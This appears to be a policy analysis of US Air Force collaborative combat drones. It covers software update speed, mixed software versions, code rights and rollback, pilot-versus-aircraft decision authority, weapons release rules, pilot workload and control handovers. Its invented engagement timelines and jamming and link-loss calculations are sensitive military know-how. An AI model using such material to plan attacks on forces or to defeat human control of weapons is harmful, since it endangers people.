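The security rules are changing. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new approach to cyber risk, and one of its ten principles covers continuous monitoring and authorisation (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, still lists the 2022 memorandum and the older risk framework in its policy library, so both apparently remain in use alongside the new approach.

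A broader software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) confirms the software pathway as the preferred one and tells the services to use continuous authorisation. Several of its requirements would affect a CCA update:

- Operational testers must accept automated test results as evidence if the tests were realistic enough.
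- Government testers must still run periodic cyber tests of their own.
- A person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that is critical to safety or security.
- Software that uses AI must meet measurable performance benchmarks before deployment, and the service must keep monitoring them during operations.

The first requirement could save weeks of repeated testing, but someone has to decide whether a simulation of Chinese jamming is "realistic enough", and the Pentagon's test office, which helps with such decisions, now has about half its former staff. The third requirement limits how much time AI coding tools can save, because a squadron would still wait a week for a change that an AI tool wrote in an hour if a qualified engineer couldn't review it until the following week.

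The instruction exempts software developed with research or prototype money until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Production CCA should therefore be subject to it by the time they enter service, if they are not already.

### Why a month can be too long

Arguments for fast updates usually cite the war in Ukraine. Alex Fink is chief executive of Swarmer, whose software coordinates groups of Ukrainian drones. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*, Fink said that tactics there change monthly and hardware "by the week", and that software can now be updated during a flight. Fink has an interest in saying this because Swarmer sells software that adapts quickly, but the monthly figure is a useful benchmark.

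If the enemy changes its jamming every T days, and an update to counter it takes L days, the update is useful for this share of the time:

f = 1 − L / T

When L is longer than T, the share is zero, because each fix arrives after the enemy has changed again. The 60-day update in the example would always arrive too late to counter monthly changes. With a 25-day update, the Air Force would have a working counter for about five days in every 30. Cutting the update time by 20 percent, to 20 days, would double that to ten days.

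The comparison with Ukraine has limits. An army that loses a few small, cheap drones to a faulty update can replace them, but a CCA is far more expensive and flies near crewed fighters. Drone units in Ukraine also meet the enemy every day and learn quickly whether a change has worked. In a short war over the Pacific, the Air Force might have time for only one or two updates, so the work it had done beforehand would be the most valuable.

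The Air Force can also respond to some new threats without changing the code. If the software reads the characteristics of enemy radars and jammers from a data file, engineers can add a new jammer to that file. They still have to test the new file, but its effects are easier to predict than those of a code change. In the example, the three-second limit could have been a setting that the squadron adjusted between flights, within a range the vendor had already tested.

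### Pilots and mixed versions

A pilot learns to predict a wingman, and an update can make those predictions wrong. Suppose a CCA used to turn left after firing a missile and now turns away from the nearest threat. The new behaviour may be better on average, but a pilot who expects a left turn could fly into its path. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* describes winning operators' trust as harder than acquiring the aircraft. The Experimental Operations Unit is writing a "playbook" of CCA tactics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Each change in behaviour could make parts of that playbook outdated.

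Inside Unmanned Systems reported that Michael Bastin of Northrop Grumman expects vendors of AI models to eventually deliver updates automatically, "already validated for safety, enabling instant deployment". That could work well for a change that pilots never notice, such as a correction to how the software measures fuel, but crews would have no time to learn a new tactic if it were deployed instantly.

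An update also takes time to reach every aircraft, so different versions may fly together. If a share u of the fleet has the new version, and the Air Force assigns aircraft without regard to version, the chance that a group of four contains both versions is

m = 1 − u⁴ − (1 − u)⁴

When half the fleet has the update, 88 percent of such groups will have a mix of old and new software. If each update takes two weeks to spread and a new one comes out every month, the fleet will be only partly updated about half the time.

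Aircraft running different software versions can fail to work together even when every message between them is valid. For example, a new version might make a CCA keep flying towards its target after firing until its partner confirms that it is tracking the target. If the partner runs the old version, which never sends that confirmation, the first jet keeps closing on the enemy. The vendor could add a time limit, or have the two aircraft compare versions when they meet and both use the older tactic. But somebody has to foresee the problem and test for it, and three versions on two types of aircraft make 21 possible pairs.

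A simpler precaution is to update a whole squadron at once and keep its aircraft together. This works in peacetime but becomes difficult when a squadron loses aircraft in combat and borrows replacements from another base.

All this favours releasing some changes faster than others. The Air Force could release data files and small corrections within days, and save changes in tactics for less frequent updates that crews have time to practise with. In a war it might accept more risk, particularly if it was already losing aircraft with the old software.

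### What delayed the F-35's software

The F-35 shows how badly updates can go on a modern fighter. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the jet a new main computer and related hardware and software. Block 4, a larger package of improvements, depends on TR-3. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, and that the programme planned to reduce its scope. TR-3 had slipped from April 2023 to 2026, according to *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays*, a summary by the National Guard Association of the United States.

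The Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year because of the delays, then began accepting them in July 2024 with a "truncated" version of the software, Defense One reported. Lockheed Martin disputes part of this history, telling Defense One that it had completed all the TR-3 hardware and software its contract required. Air Force officials later said the fleet's readiness had fallen partly because software delays left new jets unable to perform their missions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). The Pentagon's test office found that upgrades had "stagnated" and delivered no new combat capability in 2025, according to a Ground News summary, *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' Despite Iran Missions, Pentagon Report Finds*.

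Separating software from aircraft would have solved only some of these problems. One cause of the TR-3 delay was the new integrated core processor, the jet's main computer, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon cuts back F-35 upgrades to slow schedule slips* (2025). Software from another company would have had to wait for the same computer. Separation also would not have provided missing parts, or the extra power and cooling that Block 4 needs from the engine.

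Separation could have helped with delays in the software itself. The Pentagon could have turned to another supplier for some functions, and new tactics that could run on the old computer would not have had to wait for TR-3. The Air Force is now exploring a partial version of this separation. Liu and Noble describe early planning with Lockheed Martin to run AMS GRA software on a section of the F-35's existing core processor.

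If the mission autonomy software is late, the CCA programme could still repeat one part of the F-35's experience, leaving the Air Force with a growing number of aircraft that fly well but cannot yet fight. The Air Force ordered production aircraft in June 2026, a year before it expects to choose the software's primary provider. Because the jets can fly without that software, General Atomics and Anduril can keep building them even if it is late.

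### Published update times for CCA

No CCA had entered operational service by early December 2026, so no operational aircraft has an update record. The Air Force does not appear to have published how long it takes to update test aircraft between sorties or to make changes the experimental unit requests. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says operators' early experiments will inform tactics and procedures.

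A few published figures are related, but they measure other things. The in-flight switch from Hivemind to Lattice replaced one finished program with another, and the six-week fix after the YFQ-42A's crash was to flight software. Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, reported that Shield AI said its tools helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54. That figure covers developing a new capability, not changing an aircraft in a squadron.

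The Air Force should eventually have better numbers. The September instruction requires the services to measure how long software takes to go from funding to operational use and to write access to vendors' performance data into their contracts, though it doesn't require them to publish the results.

### Who holds the code, the data and the old version

The Department of War tells the services to make source code reusable across the department by default, preferably with unlimited rights and otherwise with government purpose rights. It also requires them to obtain enough rights to operate, maintain, modify and secure software over the long term. But the Air Force licenses CCA mission autonomy from vendors, who paid for at least some of the development themselves. The vendors probably keep the source code, though the Air Force has not published the licence terms.

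If a vendor went bankrupt or gave another customer priority, the Air Force would have to keep using the software as it was or switch to a competitor, unless it had the code. One common safeguard is *escrow*, in which a third party holds a copy of the code and releases it to the customer if the supplier stops supporting the product. It is unclear whether the CCA contracts include an escrow clause.

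To update a neural network, engineers need the trained model as well as the source code. If they want to retrain it in the same way, they also need the data and simulations that produced it. The September instruction requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. The record would help investigators trace a fault to its source, but it would not give the Air Force the data.

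Some of the most useful data will come from the Air Force's own flights. If its CCA record signals from a new Chinese jammer, the primary provider will want the recordings to train its software, and so will the competitors preparing for the planned fly-off. Sharing the recordings with all six companies would keep the competition fair but give more people access to sensitive intelligence. The Air Force has not said publicly whether it will do so.

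*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. The September instruction requires software to have technical mechanisms for rollback and recovery, but a squadron also needs a licence to keep using the old version and a copy it can load without contacting the vendor. Who may order a rollback is not public.

Returning to an earlier software version can be difficult. Mission plans written for the new version may not load on the old one, and crews have to return to their earlier habits. If only one squadron rolls back, mixed versions become a problem again. If the update fixed a security flaw, rolling back restores the flaw, so both the squadron's commander and the official who accepts the cyber risk would need a say in the decision.

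## How decisions are divided between the pilot and the aircraft

A software update can change how a CCA flies a patrol without changing the order the pilot gives. The Air Force has not published a full list of the orders a pilot can give, or of the decisions the aircraft must refer to a human. Test reports and official statements contain a fair amount about manoeuvre, one firm rule about weapons and very little about sensing.

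### Why the pilot gives tasks

A fighter pilot must fly a jet, manage its sensor data, assess threats and decide when to shoot. Flying a drone by hand as well would be "next to impossible", according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. Steering by radio would also need an unbroken link so that the CCA could keep sending a picture of its surroundings, and each correction would arrive slightly late. An order to patrol, however, takes one message, and the aircraft can keep following it until the next one arrives.

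Anduril tested its YFQ-44A from the start with an operator it described as "on the loop" but not in it, as Shephard Media reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test*. A person *in* the loop has to approve a step before the machine takes it, while a person *on* the loop watches the machine and intervenes if something goes wrong. General Atomics began more cautiously, flying the YFQ-42A from a ground control station in what it called a "crawl, walk, run" approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

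Tasks vary greatly in how much they delegate to the aircraft. Sending a CCA to a new waypoint delegates only the flying, while ordering two CCA to defend an area also delegates the choice of which contact to approach first and from which side. The Air Force is working towards tasks that delegate more. Its fiscal 2026 budget request listed multi-aircraft behaviours and both defensive and offensive air combat among the skills it was developing on the VENOM F-16s, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

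### Manoeuvre

Members of the Experimental Operations Unit used Anduril's Menace-T control equipment on the ground to upload mission plans to the YFQ-44A, start its taxi and takeoff, and give it tasks in flight, Janes reported. The aircraft flies itself between these commands. In a statement carried by AVweb's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Takes First Flight*, Jason Levin, an Anduril engineering executive, wrote that it "executes a mission plan on its own".

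The test reports describe orders going to the aircraft but no requests coming back, so it is unclear which actions a CCA needs the pilot's permission to take. It probably needs permission to leave its assigned area. Evading a missile is a harder case because there is little time to ask. If a missile closes at 1,000 metres per second and the CCA detects it 10 kilometres away, the CCA has ten seconds before impact. If the pilot took six seconds to answer a request, the CCA would have only four left to turn. Letting the CCA evade first and report afterwards would be sensible, but a hard turn might take it into a forbidden area or across the fighter's path. The Air Force has not published its rule for this case.

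A pilot can order a CCA to stay further away from a crewed jet, but the aircraft has to keep that distance from moment to moment. Even this routine flying needs work. Marine Colonel Derek Brannon, who directs a group that plans the future of Marine aviation, said in 2025 that "we still have a lot to learn" about flying an uncrewed aircraft next to an F-35 without a collision, TWZ reported.

### Sensing

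None of the commands reported from the F-22 tests directed a sensor. The closest evidence on sensor use is a statement by David Alexander of General Atomics after a February 2026 flight. He said the autonomy software could use onboard sensors "to make independent decisions", according to The Aviationist. He did not specify the decisions, which could have been as simple as adjusting a route around a simulated threat.

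One of the most important sensing decisions is whether to switch the radar on. Doubling the distance cuts the strength of a radar echo to a sixteenth, because the signal has to travel out and back, but it cuts the signal that a listening enemy receives directly only to a quarter. The enemy can therefore often detect the radar from further away than the radar can detect the enemy. A pilot might want a CCA to transmit while the F-22 stays silent, or might want the whole formation silent. If the CCA could decide this alone, it could give away the formation's position to get a better view of a contact. It is not public whether the CCA needs permission to switch its radar on.

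The aircraft may also decide what to report to the pilot. Reporting every contact would overwhelm the pilot, so the software has to filter them, and the pilot cannot question a decision about an aircraft that never appears on the display. A pilot could set the filter, for example to exclude contacts beyond 100 kilometres, but the software would still have to judge which faint returns were aircraft.

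### Orders from the F-22 cockpit

Three public tests show how a pilot gives these orders. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger over the Nevada Test and Training Range in an industry-funded demonstration, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit*. The tablet worked through GRACE, the Air Force's cockpit software for directing uncrewed aircraft. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reported that an L3Harris radio in each aircraft carried the messages.

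The companies disclosed little about the orders. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, referred only to "control directions", and AviationPros' *Lockheed Martin Controls UAS Drone From Cockpit of Airborne F-22 Raptor* (2025) referred only to "a specific mission profile". The flight is good evidence that the pilot of a single-seat aircraft can get an order to a drone in the air, but much weaker evidence of how complicated that order can be.

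The February 2026 test used government reference autonomy software, and the pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, patrols and simulated attacks. The cockpit display was Autonodyne's Bashi, whereas Lockheed Martin had supplied the interface in October. Pilots have now used two companies' displays to command the same type of drone from the same type of fighter, which modestly supports the Air Force's hope that controls will be interchangeable.

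Crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA in the summer of 2026 but did not control them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). An F-22 pilot first controlled one in early October, after the F-22 and a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air. The pilot sent the CCA an updated mission plan by datalink and ordered tactical manoeuvres from the cockpit, according to Anduril's account in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026). The Air Force said the CCA carried out "simulated combat tasks" but did not list them. It is not clear which cockpit display the pilot used.

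Sending a new mission plan is a broader order than changing a waypoint, because one message can replace a whole series of tasks. But the pilot in each of the three tests directed only one drone, and the published accounts do not give the pilot's workload or describe any order that the aircraft rejected.

The Air Force intends to have pilots control collaborative combat aircraft with tablets at first. Its fiscal 2026 request included 142 sets of tablets and cables at about $86,000 each, almost one for every combat-ready F-22. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, flew in a jet with a control tablet and found that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, said touchscreens might be the fastest way to begin experiments but might not be "the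 end state". His division was also studying designs with no tablet.

In some earlier experiments, the person directing the drones did not also have to fly. In 2024 Lockheed Martin put a "battle manager" in the back seat of an L-39 training jet to direct other jets standing in for drones, while someone else flew the L-39. An F-22 has only one seat, so its pilot would have to do both. If the pilot looks down at a tablet for five seconds while the F-22 and an enemy aircraft close at 500 metres per second, the two aircraft will be 2.5 kilometres closer.

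### Weapons and the July 2026 live shot

The U.S. Air Force stated its rule on weapons most clearly when it announced the YFQ-44A's first missile shot on 15 July 2026. It wrote that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one "remains exclusively with a human operator". The aircraft must therefore request permission to fire or wait for an order.

In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees several of the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests had shown that CCA can carry out the steps of using a weapon "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person decides to fire and the aircraft carries out the steps that follow, such as passing target data to the missile, opening any bay doors and releasing the missile at the right moment.

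White's phrase could also describe a much broader arrangement, in which a pilot sets the parameters in advance, for example "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes", and the CCA fires when it finds one. The human decision would then come before the target appeared. The Air Force's unqualified statement that CCA will not use weapons autonomously suggests the narrower reading, but the Air Force has not specified how precise a pilot's permission must be.

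The account of the shot omits most of what an outsider would need to judge how authority is divided in practice. The Air Force attributed control to "a human operator" but did not give the person's role or location. The operator was probably on the ground, since an F-22 pilot first controlled a CCA in flight three months later. The Air Force also did not name the mission autonomy software aboard. Both Hivemind and Lattice had flown on the YFQ-44A by then, but the aircraft can fly without either, so the test may have involved no tactical software.

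Before the shot, the jet flew with inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling, and they then tested the datalink between aircraft and weapon. The Air Force did not report an equally important test, in which permission is withheld, or cancelled at the last second, to confirm that the missile stays on the aircraft.

### One engagement as a timeline

In the invented engagement below, an F-22 pilot directs one CCA against one enemy aircraft. The CCA and the enemy fly towards each other at 250 metres per second each, so the gap closes by half a kilometre every second. The best range for a shot is 40 kilometres. The missile averages 1,000 metres per second, and distances after launch are between the missile and its target.

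| Time (seconds) | Distance (km) | Step | Who decides | Could a rule decide instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 90–85 | Detection: the CCA finds a contact, tracks it and reports it | Aircraft | Software already does |
| 10–40 | 85–70 | Identification: the pilot weighs the evidence and declares the contact hostile | Pilot | Yes, for example if two sensors agree and the contact sends no friendly reply |
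| 40–45 | 70–67.5 | Target assignment: the pilot gives the target to this CCA | Pilot | Yes, for example "the nearest CCA with a missile takes it" |
| 45–95 | 67.5–42.5 | Approach: the CCA flies to a launch position | Aircraft | Software already does |
| 95–100 | 42.5–40 | Permission: the pilot authorises one missile | Pilot | Technically yes, but the Air Force rules it out |
| 100 | 40 | Launch: the CCA releases the missile | Aircraft, on the pilot's permission | Software already carries it out |
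| 100–120 | 40–15 | Guidance: the CCA sends the missile updates on the target's position | Aircraft | Software already does |
| 120–132 | 15–0 | Final guidance: the missile's own radar takes over | Missile | Missile already does |

The pilot makes three decisions, which take 40 seconds in all, and is free for the 50 seconds of the approach. The spare time in an engagement like this is

T = (D − L) / c − w − h

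where D is the distance at detection, L is the best launch distance, c is the closing speed, w is the time the machine needs to report the contact and h is the time the human needs for decisions. Here that comes to 50 seconds. If jamming or a stealthy design hid the enemy until it was 60 kilometres away, the result would be minus ten seconds, and the CCA would fire ten seconds late, 5 kilometres inside its best range. The enemy might well have fired by then.

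Identification takes up most of the human time. Automating it would save 30 seconds, while automating target assignment or permission would save five seconds each. The Air Force could therefore keep its promise about the release of weapons and still gain most of the speed by letting software decide which aircraft are hostile. The pilot would still make the final decision, but would spend five seconds instead of 30 considering whether the target is hostile.

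The CCA continues to support the missile for 20 seconds after launch, so a pilot who realised that the target was an airliner would have a little time to act. The Air Force did not say in its July account whether the controller can call off or redirect a missile in flight.

### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

The Air Force has not decided, or at least has not made clear, how many CCA one person will manage. Proposed ratios range from three to eight CCA per fighter, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. The number depends on what the aircraft are doing, so the ratios mean little by themselves.

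Researchers who study teams of robots use a simple estimate, sometimes called *fan-out*. Adapted for a pilot with other work to do, it is

N = s(n + i) / i

where i is the time the pilot spends on one aircraft before turning to the next, n is how long that aircraft can then manage without attention, and s is the share of the pilot's time that is free for CCA. Suppose that half of it is free. On a quiet patrol, each aircraft might need ten seconds every two minutes, and the pilot could direct six. In the engagement above, each needs 40 seconds out of the 90 between its report and its best launch point, and the pilot could direct only one. If software handled identification, each would need ten seconds out of the same 90, and the pilot could direct four.

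A squadron could therefore comfortably fly six CCA per fighter before it met the enemy, but not during combat. The estimate is also generous because it assumes that the aircraft request the pilot's attention one at a time. If two make requests at once, one has to wait, and in a head-on approach the distance to the enemy shrinks by 5 kilometres during a ten-second wait. However, the pilot might have fewer identifications to make if several CCA attacked the same enemy formation, since it would have to be identified only once.

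Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, said on 1 December 2026 that operators in general already face a "massive cognitive load" that overwhelms them. He warned that connecting CCA and their sensors could mean "drowning people in the data", and said that the pilot's decisions would have to be relatively simple. He compared the ideal display to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

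The phone comparison is imperfect because phone owners rarely need to check how their phones work, while a pilot about to authorise a missile launch needs to know why the software classified a contact as hostile. A display that shows only a red symbol omits the reasons. A better one might show the symbol first and, when the pilot touches it, the two or three facts behind the classification.

Atwood's experience and Cropsey's warning are informed opinions, not measurements. A useful simulator trial would put the same fighter pilots through the same battle with one, two, four and six CCA. It would record how many enemies they shot down, how late their decisions came and how well they flew their own jets. Kills alone would not be enough, because a pilot could win the simulated battle while neglecting a threat that happened not to fire. Cropsey wants the service to make its mistakes in virtual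 trials before it puts people at risk. Virtual trials suit the study of workload well, because experimenters can add aircraft until the pilot fails.

### Checking the machine's judgement

The trial should also include deliberate errors by the software. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to check it less, which human-factors researchers call *automation complacency*. Laboratory experiments have found it in both experts and novices, mainly when they have other tasks to do at the same time. An F-22 pilot directing a CCA is in much the same position, although a pilot in combat has more reason to stay alert than a laboratory volunteer watching simulated gauges.

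The effect on identification could be large. In the earlier example, the software wrongly labelled 19 aircraft as hostile. A careful pilot who caught 80 percent of these errors would miss about four. If months of good results made the pilot hurry and catch only 30 percent, the pilot would miss about 13. The software would be no less accurate, and a human would still be recorded as approving every shot.

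Too little trust is also a problem, because a pilot who repeated the whole identification for each contact would take the same 30 seconds as before, and the automation would save no time. The Air Force could try to get pilots to check the doubtful cases thoroughly and the clear ones quickly, but that works only if the software can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

Manoeuvre leaves even less time for correction. The pilot has no stick for flying a CCA directly. If it turns the wrong way, the pilot has to notice the turn, find the right command on the display and send it, and the aircraft has to receive and obey it. A person on the loop can correct a badly placed patrol, which develops over minutes, but is too slow to prevent a collision seconds away.

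## Handing control between pilots, ground stations and services

A pilot can correct a CCA only while the aircraft accepts that pilot's orders. Several people may take turns controlling it during one sortie, and at each change it could accept orders from two people or from nobody.

### Why control has to move

The team that launches a CCA works at the airfield, where it can inspect the aircraft and see the runway. The fighter pilot who needs the CCA may be far beyond the range of the airfield's radio. Because the earth is curved, a direct radio link can reach no further than about

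d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A ground mast 10 metres high can reach a CCA flying at 10,000 metres from up to about 425 kilometres away. A fighter at the CCA's own height could reach it from about 820 kilometres, if its radio were powerful enough.

When four CCA flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, the team in Nevada could not have kept a direct link for most of the way. Trevithick and Altman were confident that crewed chase planes accompanied the drones. The Air Force declined to give details of the flight, so it is unclear who controlled them en route.

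Control also has to move if the pilot's jet is shot down or turns back with a fault. After the mission, a ground team normally takes over for the landing, perhaps at a different base.

Commanders may also want to reassign a CCA during a battle. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example in which F-35s and CCA are hunting enemy fighters when a command post learns of a threat to a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post takes control of the CCA from the flight leader and sends them to defend that aircraft, while the F-35s continue at greater risk. CSIS argues that pilots should have control when a mission needs quick adjustments, and command centres should have it when a mission needs concentrated force.

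That division is sensible, but distance limits what a command centre can achieve. At 250 metres per second, a CCA takes 32 minutes to fly 300 miles, and the attack may be over by then. The flight leader also needs warning, because the F-35s may have been relying on the CCA's missiles.

### A handover, step by step

Public accounts of CCA flights do not describe how control passes from one person to another. In the invented procedure below, a ground operator hands control of a CCA to an F-22 pilot.

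| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The pilot asks for a particular CCA and the ground operator agrees | Taking an aircraft that someone else needs |
| Identity check | The CCA checks the F-22's digital key against a list of approved controllers | An enemy posing as the pilot |
| Transfer of mission state | The F-22 receives the CCA's position, fuel, weapons, task, geozones and lost-link plan | Orders based on old information |
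| Acceptance | The pilot reviews the information and accepts control | Giving the CCA to someone too busy to direct it |
| Confirmation | The CCA switches to the pilot's orders and informs both people | Confusion over who has control |
| Failed transfer | If no acceptance arrives within 15 seconds, the CCA stays with the ground operator | A CCA with no controller |

The confirmation may itself get lost. Asking for an acknowledgement doesn't fully solve this, because the acknowledgement and any reply to it can get lost too. Two parties who communicate over an unreliable link can never both be certain that they agree, which computer scientists call the *two generals problem*.

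The practical solution is to treat the aircraft's own record of who has control as final. The CCA could number each period of control, so that when a ground operator hands over to a pilot, the operator's orders are marked 7 and the pilot's are marked 8. Once the CCA has switched to the pilot, it rejects any order marked 7, including one delayed by a slow radio network. The operator and pilot may briefly be unsure who has control, but the aircraft never obeys both at once.

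The procedure also needs a rule for permissions already given. If the ground operator authorises a missile shot just before the handover and the permission remains valid, the CCA may fire under a pilot who has not seen the evidence. Cancelling the permission would be safer, but the pilot would need a few seconds to authorise the shot again.

A destroyed F-22 cannot hand over its CCA, so the CCA has to treat missing signals as a sign of loss. Suppose the F-22 sends a short signal every five seconds, and jamming blocks one in five at random. If the CCA looked for a new controller after three missed signals in a row, it would replace its pilot by mistake four or five times an hour. Waiting for six would reduce that to about once in 27 hours, but after a real loss the CCA would spend 30 seconds without a controller, while an enemy approaching head-on came 15 kilometres closer. Real jamming often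 blocks many signals in a row, which would make false alarms more common. Naming a successor before takeoff would at least save the time needed to find one.

*Live Airborne Exchange of UAS Control* (Simpson, 2023) describes the clearest public example of an exchange between two aircraft. The British defence company QinetiQ passed control of a drone in flight between two helicopter crews. The aircrew, lent by the Royal Navy, used tablets and off-the-shelf radios after a short training course. The test is good evidence that aircrew can exchange control without specialised cockpit equipment, but it is weaker evidence about CCA because both crews used the same company's software and pilots have much less time in fighter combat.

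### Flight path, sensors and weapons

Control does not have to pass as a single package. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control stations, divides it into five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What a station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange the drone's sensor data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
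| 4 | Control and monitor the flight, except launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

In the standard's third edition, the levels are independent, so one person can point a camera while another directs the flight. The split between levels 4 and 5 suits a common way of operating the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in which a team at the airfield handles takeoff and landing and a distant crew flies the mission.

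NATO counts both sensors and weapons as payload. Level 3 alone therefore does not distinguish someone who may point a radar from someone who may release a missile, and a CCA would need that distinction.

An F-22 pilot might direct a CCA's flight and authorise its shots while an operator in a radar plane directs its radar. This gives the pilot less to do, but the two people's decisions can conflict. If the radar covers 60 degrees either side of the nose and the pilot turns the CCA south, the operator can no longer search to the north. After a launch, the missile may need target updates for another 20 seconds, and it may miss if the operator points the radar elsewhere during that time. One remedy is to give the person who authorised the shot priority in directing the radar until the missile can guide itself.

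Under A-GRA, controllers send their orders to the mission autonomy, so if control were split, that software or a gateway in front of it would have to check who may give each kind of order. Liu and Noble list work on messages to ground controllers and to a "QB", apparently the "quarterback" aircraft that directs CCA, but they do not mention dividing authority between the two.

NATO left operators' skill levels and operating procedures out of STANAG 4586. The standard states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability".

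### The Experimental Operations Unit's ground teams

The Experimental Operations Unit has shown that a small ground team can operate a CCA, at least for short exercises. At Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026, the unit's operators controlled the YFQ-44A with Anduril's Menace-T equipment, which consisted of a laptop and two rugged cases, according to The Defense Post.

Anduril said that the aircraft needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. But an Air Force photograph published in Air & Space Forces Magazine shows Anduril technicians helping the unit's airmen with maintenance, so those maintainers may not have done all the work themselves. The accounts do not give the number of people who controlled the aircraft.

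From 20 to 24 July the unit took both types of CCA to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military operators led the ground and flight operations throughout, and members of the Royal Netherlands Air Force observed, according to *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (Rogoway and Altman, 2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* reported multiple sorties, some alongside crewed aircraft. Staff from the service's operational test centre also watched, under a new procedure for collecting evidence earlier than usual.

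The Air Force did not disclose the size of the crews at Creech or the control equipment they used. The exercise is evidence that service personnel can operate both aircraft away from the manufacturers' sites, but not that they can pass control to a fighter. However, a ground team presumably handed control of a CCA to an F-22 pilot in October, since the CCA and the F-22 met only after takeoff.

Small, portable control kits would let a CCA land at an airstrip far from where it took off. During a Pacific exercise earlier in 2026, the unit used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing drone outside the CCA programme, to try out a temporary refuelling and arming site, according to *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026). A team receiving a CCA at such a site would need an approved key to take control, and would need to know which weapons were still aboard and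 whether any were faulty.

### Control across the services

The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps have agreed on a common baseline for CCA and eventually want to pass control of the aircraft back and forth during operations, according to Trevithick and Altman.

The Navy is developing one control station for all the uncrewed aircraft it buys. Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle said it was already aboard three carriers, as reported in TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*.

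A common message standard is not enough to hand over control of a CCA if the aircraft's radios are incompatible. The F-22 has its own datalink for sharing data with other F-22s, and researchers have used an XQ-58 drone to relay communications between F-22s and F-35s, TWZ reported. To switch from the control of an Air Force F-22 to that of a Navy F-35, a CCA would need either radios that work with both fighters or another aircraft to relay the messages.

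No public test appears to have passed a CCA from one service to another in flight. The closest tests used General Atomics' MQ-20 and demonstrated separate parts of the process:

- **Control by a Navy station.** In November 2024 the Navy's control station in Maryland commanded an MQ-20 flying from California. It was the first time that the station had commanded an aircraft in flight, according to NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy, General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station*.
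- **Control by satellite.** An F-35 pilot on the ground sent commands to an airborne MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit, according to European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). A link of this kind avoids the limit set by the earth's curvature.
- **Shared mission plans.** In September 2026 the Navy's planning system supplied objectives, constraints and threats in A-GRA's format to an MQ-20's mission software, as General Atomics described in Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026).

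In a more convincing test, an Air Force team would launch a CCA, a Navy pilot would take control, and the Air Force would take control back for landing. The testers should also cut the link halfway through a transfer to check that the CCA stays with the right controller. Commanders would have to decide beforehand what the Navy pilot could order the aircraft to do.

### When the link fails

Jamming, a damaged antenna or a mountain blocking the signal can leave a CCA with no controller. Under STANAG 4586, the operator chooses how the drone will respond to losing contact while planning the mission. Some plans send it home by a preset route, while others give more weight to finishing the task.

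A CCA that continues its task remains useful but may be following outdated orders. If it returns home at once, an enemy can remove it from the battle just by jamming it. Loitering gives the link time to recover, but a repeated circuit makes the aircraft easier to hit. The time available for loitering is

t = F − d / v − R

where F is the flying time left in the tanks, d is the distance home, v is the speed and R is the reserve. With an hour of fuel, a base 300 kilometres away, a speed of 250 metres per second and a ten-minute reserve, the CCA could wait for 30 minutes.

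Planners could combine these responses. For example, a CCA could continue its patrol for two minutes, fly back to where the link last worked, wait there and then return to base. Nearby pilots would need to know the plan in advance, because the aircraft could not send them its route.

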